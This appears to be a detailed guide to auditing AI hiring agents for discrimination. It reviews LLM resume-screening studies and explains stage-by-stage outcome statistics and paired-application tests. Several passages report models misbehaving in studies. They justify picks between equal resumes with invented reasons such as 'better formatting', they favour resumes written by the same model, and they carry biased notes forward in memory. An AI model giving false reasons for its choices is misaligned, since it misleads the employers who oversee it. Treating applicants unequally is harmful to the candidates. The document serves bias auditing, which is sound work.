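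Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own resumes. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The models date from 2024, and the simulation assumes that applicants submit the model's text unedited, though many people edit it.

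Using a particular chatbot is not a protected trait, so this preference isn't unlawful in itself, but it could cause a disparate impact. If older applicants are less likely to have a chatbot write their resumes, a hiring agent that rewards AI-written text would reject them more often. The employer would struggle to justify the practice, because the quality of the applicants was the same. The name experiments would not detect this, since both applicants in a pair have the same text.

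### Whether models pick the better candidate

A hiring process can be unbiased and still choose candidates badly. Tossing a coin would give every group an impact ratio of about 1, but it would choose the better of two candidates only half the time. An employer needs to know whether its hiring agent chooses the better candidate more often than that, which an impact ratio doesn't measure.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested language models without relying on human recruiters' opinions, which may be wrong. They collected 186 job descriptions and generated resumes that met exactly the stated requirements. They produced worse versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and better versions by adding preferred ones. In each pair, one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more, so there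 was a correct choice.

When the candidates differed by one qualification, the nine models chose the better-qualified candidate in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model was choosing and which had generated the resumes. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind. GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama models did much worse. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025.

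These figures count declining to choose as an error, so they look worse than they are. For the typical model, 93% of errors were failures to choose and 7% were choices of the worse candidate. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception and picked the worse candidate in about two thirds of its errors. Declining to choose is reasonable if a recruiter will then look at both resumes, but a hiring agent with ten interview places and nobody to ask has to choose. The study's most difficult comparison, between candidates who differ by a single qualification, is probably common among the leading applicants for a competitive job.

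Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of resumes with equal qualifications but different signs of race and sex. Most models failed to declare a tie, the correct answer, in more than a tenth of cases, and some justified their choice by citing "better formatting" when the resumes looked alike. When the researchers made the models choose, they generally selected White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model in the study, but it still selected some groups more often than others when candidates were equally qualified.

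A good score on this test doesn't prove that an employer's hiring process is job-related. Castleman and colleagues use "criterion validity" to mean whether the qualifications in the advert affect the model's choice, but under the Uniform Guidelines it means that scores predict performance at work. A model could follow an advert perfectly even if the advert asks for a degree that the job doesn't need. The test resumes were also unusually tidy, and average accuracy fell by nine points with real resumes from an online forum.

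The Indian audit shows how a shortlisting threshold can erase a difference that appears in a model's scores. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 gave an average score of 72.0 to a resume with all the required qualifications, and 59.5 after Roy and colleagues removed three of them. But when they asked the same model to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted every version every time. When they asked which qualifications were present, it identified only 26% of the missing ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that tests only the scores could wrongly conclude that the agent will reject people who lack a required qualification.

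### From one screening call to a whole hiring agent

In nearly all these experiments, researchers send a model one request and record one answer. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that screening has received more research attention than any other stage of hiring. None of the bias tests covers the strongest models on sale in December 2026, though they include small, cheap models of the kind an employer might use to screen thousands of people.

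*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a whole agentic hiring process. In its hiring committee, AI agents playing a technical lead, a developer and a recruiter screened each candidate, and agents playing a vice-president, a hiring manager and an HR director then decided on those who passed. The agents scored candidates separately and debated when they disagreed. The researchers started with real CVs and varied details such as names, age, university, hobbies and career gaps. They collected 311,494 records using GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Qwen-3.5-flash.

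The committees hired candidates with and without career gaps at similar rates but treated them differently during the process. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agents expressed suspicion in their private assessments about the employment history of 94% of candidates with a gap and 32% of those without. Candidates from top universities scored 0.14 to 0.32 points higher than those from the lowest tier, although their hiring rates differed by only one or two percentage points. In one British comparison, the agents asked for further checks on 35.7% of Black candidates and 30.5% of White ones. When a single agent made the decision, it asked for checks on more than 87% of each group.

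Zhao and colleagues conclude that fair final results can hide unfair treatment earlier in the process. That seems right, but the final results may look fair mainly because the committees hired almost everyone. In the baseline for a later set of runs, they hired 92.5% of candidates. With so few rejections, a lower score rarely changes whether someone is hired. If an employer hires only two out of a hundred people, the same difference in scores could decide who gets the jobs.

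The study is also artificial in some ways. The researchers required the agents to write private assessments, which may have encouraged suspicions that would otherwise have had no effect. Nobody carried out the further checks. Age was one of the details the researchers varied, but not one of the three main problems they identified. The committee covers two stages and a final decision, but it does not search for applicants, interview them or set their pay.

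Testing the underlying model for bias isn't enough, because the agent's procedure also affects who passes. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, GPT-5.5 passed 8 of 200 borderline applications in a single call. When two agents using the same model discussed the applications, they passed 50. For Claude Opus 4.7, the number rose from 15 to 29. The study did not test for demographic bias, so its results don't show whether the additional places went equally to different groups.

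A hiring agent may summarise a resume and then judge the candidate from the summary, so bias in the summary could affect the judgement. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how names alter such summaries. An auditor who tests only the final judgement, using the same summary for everyone, would miss any bias in how the agent writes summaries.

Researchers have run proper field experiments on interviews, but with people making the decisions. These include the Anna experiment and *Better Together* (2025), where a hiring manager who didn't know which group each applicant was in made the final choice. None of the works Zhao and Wei reviewed evaluated a recruiting system's usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

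Memory may be the least studied part of a hiring agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent can draw a mistaken inference about someone, such as "likely low income", and carry it into every later interaction, but it offers no measurements. In hiring, an agent might note after a missed call that an applicant seemed unreliable, then score that person's next three applications lower. A paired audit that invents a new applicant for every test would never find this, because the agent would have no earlier notes on the applicant.

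## Auditing the agent's results at each stage and from start to finish

An outcome audit uses the records of real applicants, so it measures a hiring agent as the employer runs it, with its full prompt, memory and thresholds. It shows whether one group did worse than another and at which stage, but not why, because the groups may differ in qualifications as well as in how the agent treated them.

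In a hypothetical example, a hiring agent filled one type of job over a year by screening resumes, interviewing people and making offers. Group A had 1,200 applicants, of whom 480 passed the screen, 240 passed the interview and 48 received offers. Group B had 800 applicants, of whom 280 passed the screen, 126 passed the interview and 22 received offers.

### Stages and groups

The auditor first lists every point at which an applicant can drop out, including any the hiring agent creates that nobody planned, such as a follow-up email that some applicants never answer. The count for each stage should include everyone who entered it. If the software creates an interview record only when a call ends normally, applicants whose calls failed are missing from the figures, and the pass rate looks higher than it was.

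The auditor then needs to know each applicant's group, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the applicants. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, advises employers to tell applicants that these answers are for record-keeping and to store them separately from the applications. When an agent does the hiring, this means storing the answers in a database the agent has no permission to read. The auditor later matches them to the applications by ID number.

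Those answers explain the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which do not apply to age or disability. The arithmetic works equally well for age, though, so an employer worried about a case like *Mobley* should compare applicants aged 40 and over with younger ones.

### Rates, ratios and how they compound

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
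| Screening | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.875 | 2.26 |
| Interview | 240 of 480 (50%) | 126 of 280 (45%) | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Offer | 48 of 240 (20%) | 22 of 126 (17.5%) | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Whole process | 48 of 1,200 (4.0%) | 22 of 800 (2.75%) | 0.69 | 1.49 |

The whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though every stage passes it. A group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each stage, so the overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios: 0.875 × 0.90 × 0.873 = 0.69. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) derives a similar result for a two-stage hiring model and adds that a given bias leads to the same final outcome whichever stage it enters.

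Because ratios compound across stages, an employer can also make its figures look better by dividing the process into more stages. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, three stages with equal ratios need at least 0.93 each, and seven need at least 0.97. An auditor who applies the 0.8 threshold to each of seven stages could pass a process with an overall ratio as low as 0.21.

The Guidelines assess the whole process first and normally examine individual stages only if the overall results show a disparity. Since *Teal*, an employer can't safely rely on fair overall results alone, so the auditor should always calculate figures for both the whole process and each stage. Stage figures would matter even more if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that applicants must prove that the challenged practice itself, rather than another of the employer's practices, caused the disparity.

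### Whether the gap could be chance

The last column of the table comes from the two-proportion test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here *p_A* and *p_B* are the two groups' selection rates, *n_A* and *n_B* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only 5% of the time.

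At the screening stage, 760 of 2,000 applicants passed, so *p* is 0.38 and the denominator is 0.0222. The gap of 0.05 is 2.26 times the denominator, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. For the whole process, 70 of 2,000 applicants received offers, so *p* is 0.035 and the denominator is 0.0084. The gap of 0.0125 is 1.49 times the denominator, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time.

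The screening gap passes the four-fifths rule but is statistically significant, while the overall gap fails the four-fifths rule but is not significant. The results differ because the four-fifths rule measures only the size of the disparity, whereas the *z* test measures how strong the evidence is that any disparity exists. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on the number of selections, which was 760 at the screening stage but only 70 at the end.

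*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval for every fairness measure, and an outcome audit should do the same. The 95% interval for the screening ratio runs from 0.78 to 0.98, so the disparity is probably real but may be small. The interval for the overall ratio runs from 0.42 to 1.13, so group B's chances of an offer could be anywhere from less than half of group A's to slightly better.

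The second result does not rule out adverse impact. The EEOC relies mainly on the four-fifths rule because significance tests often miss large, real differences in small samples. The agency does excuse an employer if selecting one different person would put the other group ahead, but that exception doesn't apply here. Giving one of group A's offers to someone in group B would raise the ratio only to 0.73, and it would take seven such swaps to put group B ahead.

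An impact ratio above 0.8 at the screening stage does not rule out adverse impact. The EEOC treats a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Its example is an arrest-record check that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The impact ratio is about 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to fail. In this section's example, 40 more people in group B would have reached the interview at group A's pass rate, a difference an employer would struggle to call trivial.

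More data would shrink the uncertainty without necessarily changing the ratio. If the overall rates stayed at 4.0% and 2.75%, the gap would become statistically significant at about 3,500 applicants. Because results fluctuate, the employer would need about 7,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. With very large numbers of applicants, almost any gap becomes significant. Among 200,000 applicants split between the groups in the same proportions, pass rates of 40% and 39% would give a *z* of about 4.5, and the auditor would have to judge whether one percentage point matters.

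An intermediate total can be more informative than the individual stages or the end result. From application to passing the interview, the rates are 20% and 15.75%, which gives a ratio of 0.79 and a *z* of 2.41. This gap fails both tests, and no row of the table does. The intermediate total combines the effects of two stages and still includes 366 successful people.

The auditor has now made five comparisons, however, and each one increases the chance of a false positive. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by p-value, smallest first. With five comparisons, the first p-value must be below 1%, the second below 2%, and so on up to 5%; a result also counts if one further down the list meets its threshold. None of the five meets its threshold. The case against this hiring agent is therefore weaker than a *z* of 2.41 would be from a single comparison,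 but a disparity in the same direction at all three stages is still worth investigating, and a false alarm would take up only some of the employer's staff time.

### Combined groups and small ones

The auditor should repeat the calculations for combinations of race and sex. New York's Local Law 144 requires this, while the EEOC only asks employers to keep records that make it possible.

Suppose that A and B are racial groups and half of each are women. The screen passes 40% of both men and women in group A, but 39% of group B's men (156 of 400) and 31% of its women (124 of 400). The totals are the same as before. The ratio is 0.875 by race and 0.92 by sex, so both pass the four-fifths rule. Compared with group A's women, group B's women have a ratio of 0.775, which fails the rule, and *z* is 2.9. Comparing by race alone or by sex alone doesn't show that nearly all of group B's disadvantage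 at this stage falls on its women.

Each division of the data leaves fewer people to compare. When a cell of the table contains only a few people, the two-proportion test is unreliable, so auditors use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly but can't make up for too little data. Under the Guidelines, when a group has too few selections, employers should keep collecting data and consider results from a longer period or from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere. A report can leave out a small group as long as someone keeps a running total of its results.

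### Averages across jobs and months

Combining results across jobs can hide disparities in individual jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained about 4 million real applications from pymetrics, a vendor that scored people on how they played online games. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier company research had also found nothing of concern in pooled figures. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 17.6% of those with enough data showed a statistically significant disparity against Black applicants, with a ratio below four-fifths. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing, 10.6% still did. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions like these.

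Combining results across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose this section's 2,000 applicants had applied for two jobs, one whose screen passes 50% of applicants from each group and one whose screen passes 30%. If 600 people from group A and 200 from group B applied for the first job, and 600 from each group applied for the second, the combined pass rates would be 40% for group A and 35% for group B. The agent would have treated both groups identically, but a larger share of group B would have applied for the job with the lower pass rate.

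The audit should therefore examine one job at a time. Pooled data from many employers is still useful for finding people whom the same software rejects everywhere, which no single employer could see in its own records. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of those who applied for ten positions were not recommended for any of them, more than chance would predict.

Pooling results over time can hide a disparity, just as pooling across jobs can. Suppose the vendor replaced the language model on 1 July. The screen passed 40% of both groups before that date, and 40% of group A and 30% of group B afterwards. With equal numbers of applicants in each half of the year, the annual pass rates are again 40% and 35%, a ratio of 0.875, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for the current model is only 0.75, with a *z* of 3.2. The auditor should start a new series whenever the model, the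 prompt or a threshold changes.

Disparities can drift even when nothing is known to have changed. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Men and women did equally well on average over the whole period, but women's impact ratio was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

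### Missing answers, guesses and withdrawals

Many applicants don't state their group. Gender was missing from 24% of the Barcelona records, and race from about 60% of the pymetrics ones. A simple check is to calculate the overall ratio for the most extreme ways the missing applicants could be divided between the groups. Suppose the example had another 200 applicants who didn't state their group, in addition to the original 2,000, and ten of them received offers. If those ten all belonged to group A and the other 190 to group B, the overall ratio would be 0.46. If it were the other way round, group B would have the higher selection rate. Both extremes are unlikely, but a result is more trustworthy if it holds across most of the range between them.

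Some auditors fill in missing data on race or sex by guessing from names. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make a disparity look smaller. If software guessed correctly for 80% of each group, and its errors were unrelated to who passed, the screening ratio in the example would rise from 0.875 to about 0.93, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. Guesses may be good enough for an internal warning system, but an audit that relies on them and finds no disparity is weak evidence that none exists.

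Withdrawals are harder, because the correct treatment depends on why the person left. The EEOC excludes anyone who withdraws voluntarily from the calculation. Suppose that 40 of the 280 people in group B who reached the interview ended the call early, and nobody in group A did. Excluding them raises group B's pass rate from 45% to 52.5%, which is higher than group A's. That is fair if they had found other jobs, but not if they gave up because the voice interviewer couldn't understand them, since those are the people the audit should find. The EEOC also warns that an employer may have to justify standards that discourage one group disproportionately. The auditor should calculate the rate both ways and, if the answers differ, contact some of the people who left.

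### People who never entered the pool

Selection rates don't show when a group is missing from the candidate pool. The Barcelona data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, so an impact ratio for them would have been undefined. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the pool with official labour-force statistics. A complete absence is more likely to come from a filter, a rule or a fault in the data than from a lack of interest among older people.

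An employer can make the same comparison. Suppose the people qualified for the job in the local area are split evenly between groups A and B. Group B applied at 0.67 times group A's rate (800 against 1,200). Multiplying that by the overall ratio of 0.69 gives 0.46, so a qualified local person in group B was less than half as likely as one in group A to get an offer.

That figure is a reason to examine the advertising, but doesn't by itself show that the hiring agent did anything wrong. People decide for themselves where to apply, and *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) notes that application rates can differ because a group presumes the employer is biased. But neutral targeting instructions don't rule out a problem. Galdón-Clavell cites an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) in which fewer women than men saw adverts for science and technology careers, although the advertiser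 had targeted both equally. So the auditor needs the advertising platform's report of who saw the advert as well as the agent's record of whom it targeted.

Sourcing is easier to test because the hiring agent writes the search. If the query is saved, an auditor can remove one criterion at a time, rerun the search and compare the profiles it returns. If dropping "graduated since 2015" adds mostly people over 40, that criterion was screening out older candidates.

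The law on this point is less clear. The Guidelines do not treat recruitment as a selection procedure. Proposed additions to the EEOC's questions and answers would keep that exemption but allow disparate impact analysis of every search criterion, using census or workforce data. In their example, an employer searches its database for printers with two years' experience and finds 120 people, 50 of whom express interest and follow the application procedures. Only those 50 count as applicants, but the employer may still have to justify the two-year requirement. This seems the right approach to a hiring agent because its search can eliminate far more people than its resume screen.

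### The logs an audit needs

| Record | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Applicant ID, job, and time of entry to each stage | Counting everyone who should be in each selection rate |
| How the stage ended: pass, rejection, withdrawal, no reply or technical failure | Testing different treatments of people who left |
| Score, threshold, and the criterion that decided the outcome | Tracing a gap to its source and trying other thresholds |
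| Version of the model, prompt and settings | Separating results before and after a change |
| Any decision a person made or altered | Separating the recruiters' effect from the agent's |
| Search queries, profiles found, people contacted, and reports of who saw each advert | Checking who could have applied |
| Group membership, in a separate database | Comparing the groups |

The Barcelona agency's staff didn't record which keywords they had searched for, the platform kept no record of the profiles it left out, and the agency didn't systematically find out whom employers hired. Nobody can reconstruct those stages now. Bommasani and colleagues could rerun the pymetrics models and get the same answers as before, but a language model may not give the same answers when rerun.

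American employers may soon have less of a legal duty to keep such records. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to withdraw the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027, and separately proposed to end the Guidelines' requirement to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity. Employers would still be wise to keep them, because a company that discards its data may lose its best defence. The Guidelines currently let enforcement agencies infer adverse impact from missing records if a group is also underrepresented in the job.

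### How often to repeat the audit

The Guidelines and New York's law call for a calculation at least once a year. A year is too long to wait after a change to a hiring agent's model, prompt or threshold.

In the example, about 167 people apply each month, too few for a monthly test of the resume screen to detect a gap smaller than roughly 15 percentage points. Running that test every month would also create a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year, even if the process were perfectly fair. An employer of this size could sensibly check each month for technical failures and unanswered messages, which need no statistics, calculate cumulative ratios each quarter, and do the full audit annually. An employer with 2,000 applicants a week could run the whole screening analysis every week, with a correction for the repeated tests.

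When the vendor announces a new model, the employer can run last year's 2,000 resumes through it before switching and compare each group's pass rate with the rate under the old model. This works for the resume screen but not for the interview, because the new model's questions would have been different, and so would the applicants' answers.

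## Testing the agent with paired applications

The outcome audit in the example found that group B passed the resume screen less often than group A, but it could not show why. A paired audit tests one possible reason, that the agent reacts to a name or other signal of group membership. If two applications differ only in that signal and one version consistently does better, the signal is the cause.

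The test misses other causes of a disparity. A hiring agent that marks everyone down for career gaps would pass, because it treats a man's name and a woman's name alike, even if the rule screens out far more women. The audit also can't measure how many real applicants lose out, since the auditor chose the resumes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) similarly notes that a changed result shows influence within the model, not causation in the real world. It also found that this method identifies individual biased decisions better than a group ratio does, though on scoring models its authors had trained. An employer needs both paired results, which mostly help to prove or rebut disparate treatment, and outcome results, which mostly do the same for disparate impact.

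### Building the pairs

The best starting material is the employer's own job descriptions and past applicants' resumes, with identifying details removed. An employer without usable resumes can generate them from its job adverts, as Castleman and colleagues did, but someone should read a sample. Castleman's team checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the resume's opening summary.

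Some of the resumes should be close to the pass mark. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on shortlisting applicants, and most accepted everyone, which left no disparity to measure. Other resumes should describe clearly unqualified candidates. Yashwant and colleagues include these because a system might promote weak candidates whose resumes contain a favoured signal, and an audit that used only strong candidates would miss this.

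The signal should change as little else as possible, which is harder than it sounds:

| Trait | Possible signal | What else it may change | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | First name and surname | Impression of class or nationality | Use many names for each group |
| Sex | First name, title or pronouns | "Mrs." also suggests marriage | Use "Ms." or no title |
| Age | Graduation year | Apparent length of career | List the same recent jobs in both versions |
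| Disability | Membership or award | Adds an achievement | Give the other version an equivalent one |
| Career gap | Employment dates | Years of experience | Keep total experience equal |

Using many names prevents one unusual name from driving the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each combination of race and sex, and none appeared on more than 12 resumes. They also checked whether models interpreted the signals as intended. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because the models gave no definite answer. If an agent doesn't detect a signal, finding no difference in how it treats the versions is weak evidence that it is fair.

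When paired applications differ in several traits, it is unclear which trait caused a different result. Keita and colleagues gave the male and female versions the same descriptive phrases. In the cases where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap in estimated salary. All nine variants in Yashwant and colleagues' example change at least two traits. One is female, older, further from the job and bilingual, so a lower rank for that variant would not show which trait mattered.

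Every resume should also appear equally often with each group's names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that they got this wrong in one part of their own audit. Black names were on weaker applications, which produced an apparent gap of 0.32 standard deviations in the ratings. When they compared the same applications under different names, the gap shrank to 0.01.

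### Counting the pairs that split

For a resume screen, the auditor submits the two versions separately and in random order, so that the model can't compare them. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 pairs. The agent passes both versions in 340 pairs, rejects both in 560, passes only the group A version in 60, and passes only the group B version in 40. Group A's pass rate is 40% and group B's is 38%, a gap of two percentage points.

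Only the pairs that split contain information about the gap. If the signal had no effect, each split would be equally likely to favour either group, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the splits depart from that, where *b* and *c* are the numbers favouring each group:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{100}} = 2.0$$

Chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven about 5% of the time. If the sample were half as large with the same proportions, 50 pairs would split 30 to 20, *z* would be 1.4, and chance would produce a result at least that uneven about 16% of the time. The gap would still be two points, but the evidence for it would be weaker. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the auditor would need about 2,000 pairs.

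The two-proportion test from the outcome audit would give a *z* of only 0.9 for pass rates of 40% and 38%, because it ignores that the resumes match. Pairing therefore makes the same number of applications far more informative.

A *z* of 2.0 is borderline. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c*. Here it gives 1.9, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96. It is sensible to run more pairs, which costs very little. Their result for GPT-3.5-turbo was much clearer. Of 24,024 pairs, 953 split in favour of the White-coded name and 443 in favour of the Black-coded one, which gives a *z* of about 13.6.

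Some pairs will split by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. To measure how often this happens, the auditor submits some applications twice, unchanged. If 90 in 1,000 of these identical pairs split, most of the 100 splits in the example are probably noise too. Noise favours neither group on average, so it doesn't explain a consistent gap, but it makes a real one harder to detect. Averaging several runs of each version reduces the noise. Roy and colleagues ran each resume 20 times, even though they had chosen the setting meant to make the answers consistent.

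Repeated runs are no substitute for more resumes, however. A hundred pairs run ten times each still give a sample of only a hundred pairs. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem because they built four pairs for each job advert, so they resampled whole adverts when they calculated the uncertainty.

Scores can reveal smaller differences than pass/fail decisions, but comparing many groups at once can mislead. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) scored six versions of each application, one for each combination of three racial groups and two sexes. In an early draft, they found that the range from the highest score to the lowest was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same application, and took this as substantial disparity. But the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance could account for most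 of the range they found. An auditor with six versions should compare their range with that of six runs of one unchanged application. The auditor can also shuffle the group labels within each set of versions thousands of times and count how often the shuffled group averages differ by at least as much as the real ones.

### Position, labels and ties

When a hiring agent compares applicants with each other, the order in which they are presented and the answers the agent is allowed to give can create a disparity unrelated to the applicants. Chen and Xiao showed this in September 2026 with 41,717 comparisons, using 620 resumes for professional jobs in Sydney. The versions of each resume differed only in a section on community activities and interests. This section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, gave no hint of background, or was left out.

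When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever resume came first. They also tended to prefer a resume with the extra section to one without it. Forced comparisons with Anglo resumes produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination under the four-fifths rule. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

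The order in which applicants are listed could by itself mislead an auditor. Suppose a model picks the first-listed applicant 80% of the time, regardless of the names. An auditor who always lists the White-named applicant first will record selection rates of 80% and 20%, a ratio of 0.25. Running each pair in both orders brings both rates to 50%. If the winner changes when the order does, the auditor should count the pair as a tie.

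The direction of position bias varies, so the auditor can't simply correct for a known preference for the first applicant. Roy and colleagues found that all four models they tested picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of one model's apparent preference for the first resume to its label, "A", so the auditor should shuffle the labels separately from the order.

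Vohra and Ravikiran compared the size of these effects in a preregistered audit, fixing the main test before they collected data. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When models ranked four applicants, being listed first gave an applicant an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. Position may matter at least as much as demographics, but the data could not establish that it matters more.

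The drawback of allowing ties is that a tie reveals very little. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of applications that differed only in the racial associations of the names, but also every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. This is unsurprising because the prompt allowed equal ranks and the applications were otherwise the same. To get informative rankings, the researchers mixed applications of different quality, with each racial group appearing equally often at each quality level and in each position.

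They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to find out what the test could detect. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who finds no disparity should therefore state how large one would have to be for the audit to detect it.

Chen and Xiao are right that a forced choice is a poor measure of racial preference. But an agent can't declare a tie when interview places are limited, and if it favours whoever comes first, real applicants lose interviews. The auditor should test the answer format the agent uses, then swap the order of applicants and allow ties to find out whether the agent is responding to the group signal or to position. A preference for position can itself cause ethnic disparity. For example, if the software lists applicants alphabetically, an agent that prefers the top of the list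 will disadvantage groups whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet.

### What remains when the name is gone

Many employers remove names before screening. Two applications that differ only in name then look identical to the agent, so the audit will show no disparity even if the agent treats applicants differently based on other clues to their background.

Chen and Xiao removed names and gave every resume the same language entry, "English", then had the models predict each applicant's background. On average, the models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. Accuracy was 100% with explicit cues and ranged from 8.6% to 69% with faint ones, depending on the model. Tan and colleagues (2026) had earlier attributed such leakage mainly to the languages applicants list, which software can easily delete because they have their own field. Volunteering and hobbies are harder to remove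 because applicants describe them in ordinary sentences.

Schools, professional societies and job titles can reveal group membership too. In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) removed explicit references to gender from biographies and found that words such as "actress" and "waitress" remained. Graduation years are an obvious clue to age.

A model that can guess someone's background won't necessarily act on it. In Chen and Xiao's scoring test, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Leakage is best used to decide what the paired audit should vary. The auditor can ask a separate model to guess each applicant's group from a redacted application and cite the phrases it relied on, then build pairs in which one application replaces those phrases with neutral equivalents. The replacements have to be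 equally relevant to the job. Replacing "fluent Vietnamese" with "fluent French" is a fair test for a warehouse job, but not for a job serving Vietnamese customers.

### Running the whole process

Despite its name, *AgentFairBench* tests single requests to a model. In its "panel" condition, one model simulates a debate between two reviewers and then answers. To test a hiring agent, the auditor has to follow each applicant from the application form to an offer or a rejection, because the agent's own searches, notes and follow-up questions can introduce bias that testing single requests would miss.

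The safest place to run paired applications is a copy of the live system that cannot contact anyone outside, so that invented applicants don't take interview slots from real ones. The copy needs the same model version, prompts, tools and thresholds as the original, because a result for one model and threshold is weak evidence about another combination. For each of their four models, Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated the resumes the model would shortlist from those it would reject, and these scores ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100.

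Testers should save a copy of the agent's live memory and restore it before every run. Otherwise, the agent may remember the first version of an application and treat the second as a duplicate or a fraud. Wiping the memory also avoids this, but it removes anything the agent has learned from past hiring, which may include bias. Gharat and colleagues built a recruitment agent that remembered whom each of 1,000 simulated recruiters had previously shortlisted. They gave it lists of ten men and ten women to rank, and measured men's share of the ranking, with higher places counting for more. That share was 58% if the recruiter's past choices had been male and 40% if they had been female. When memory also influenced the search for candidates, the shares were 69% and 21%. *Memories That Discriminate* likewise found that bias entered at several steps of a hiring agent's work, even though the underlying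 model had received safety training.

If the agent ranks applicants against each other, the auditor should put one version of the application into a fixed pool of other applicants, run the process, and repeat it with the other version in the same pool. Changing everyone in the pool would hide a penalty that applies equally to all of them. Yashwant and colleagues rank each candidate only against others with the same variant, so if a model took ten points off every older applicant, their ranks would stay the same. The paper's separate comparison of scores would reveal the penalty.

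The auditor should record the first stage at which the two versions diverge. Later stages then receive different material, so any further differences may simply follow from the first. The versions can also diverge before any decision. Zhao and colleagues log each score, vote and request for further checks, and an auditor can compare these even when both applicants pass.

Final offers alone are usually too rare to test. If the agent makes offers to 2% of test applicants, 1,000 pairs produce only 40 offers. Even if no pair received two offers, the result would be statistically significant only if one group received at least 27 of the 40, a disparity of about two to one. The auditor should therefore supplement the complete runs with pairs that start at the interview or offer stage.

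### Interviews

Two interviews can't be perfectly matched, because the agent chooses its questions as it goes and the answers depend on them. Auditors can still test parts of an interview under controlled conditions.

The auditor tests the scoring by submitting the same transcript under different names. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Rao and colleagues (2025) that varied names associated with gender, caste and region on Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect. The auditor can test the speech recognition by having people with different accents or speech impairments record the same answers, then comparing the transcripts with the script. Neither test covers the agent's choice of questions.

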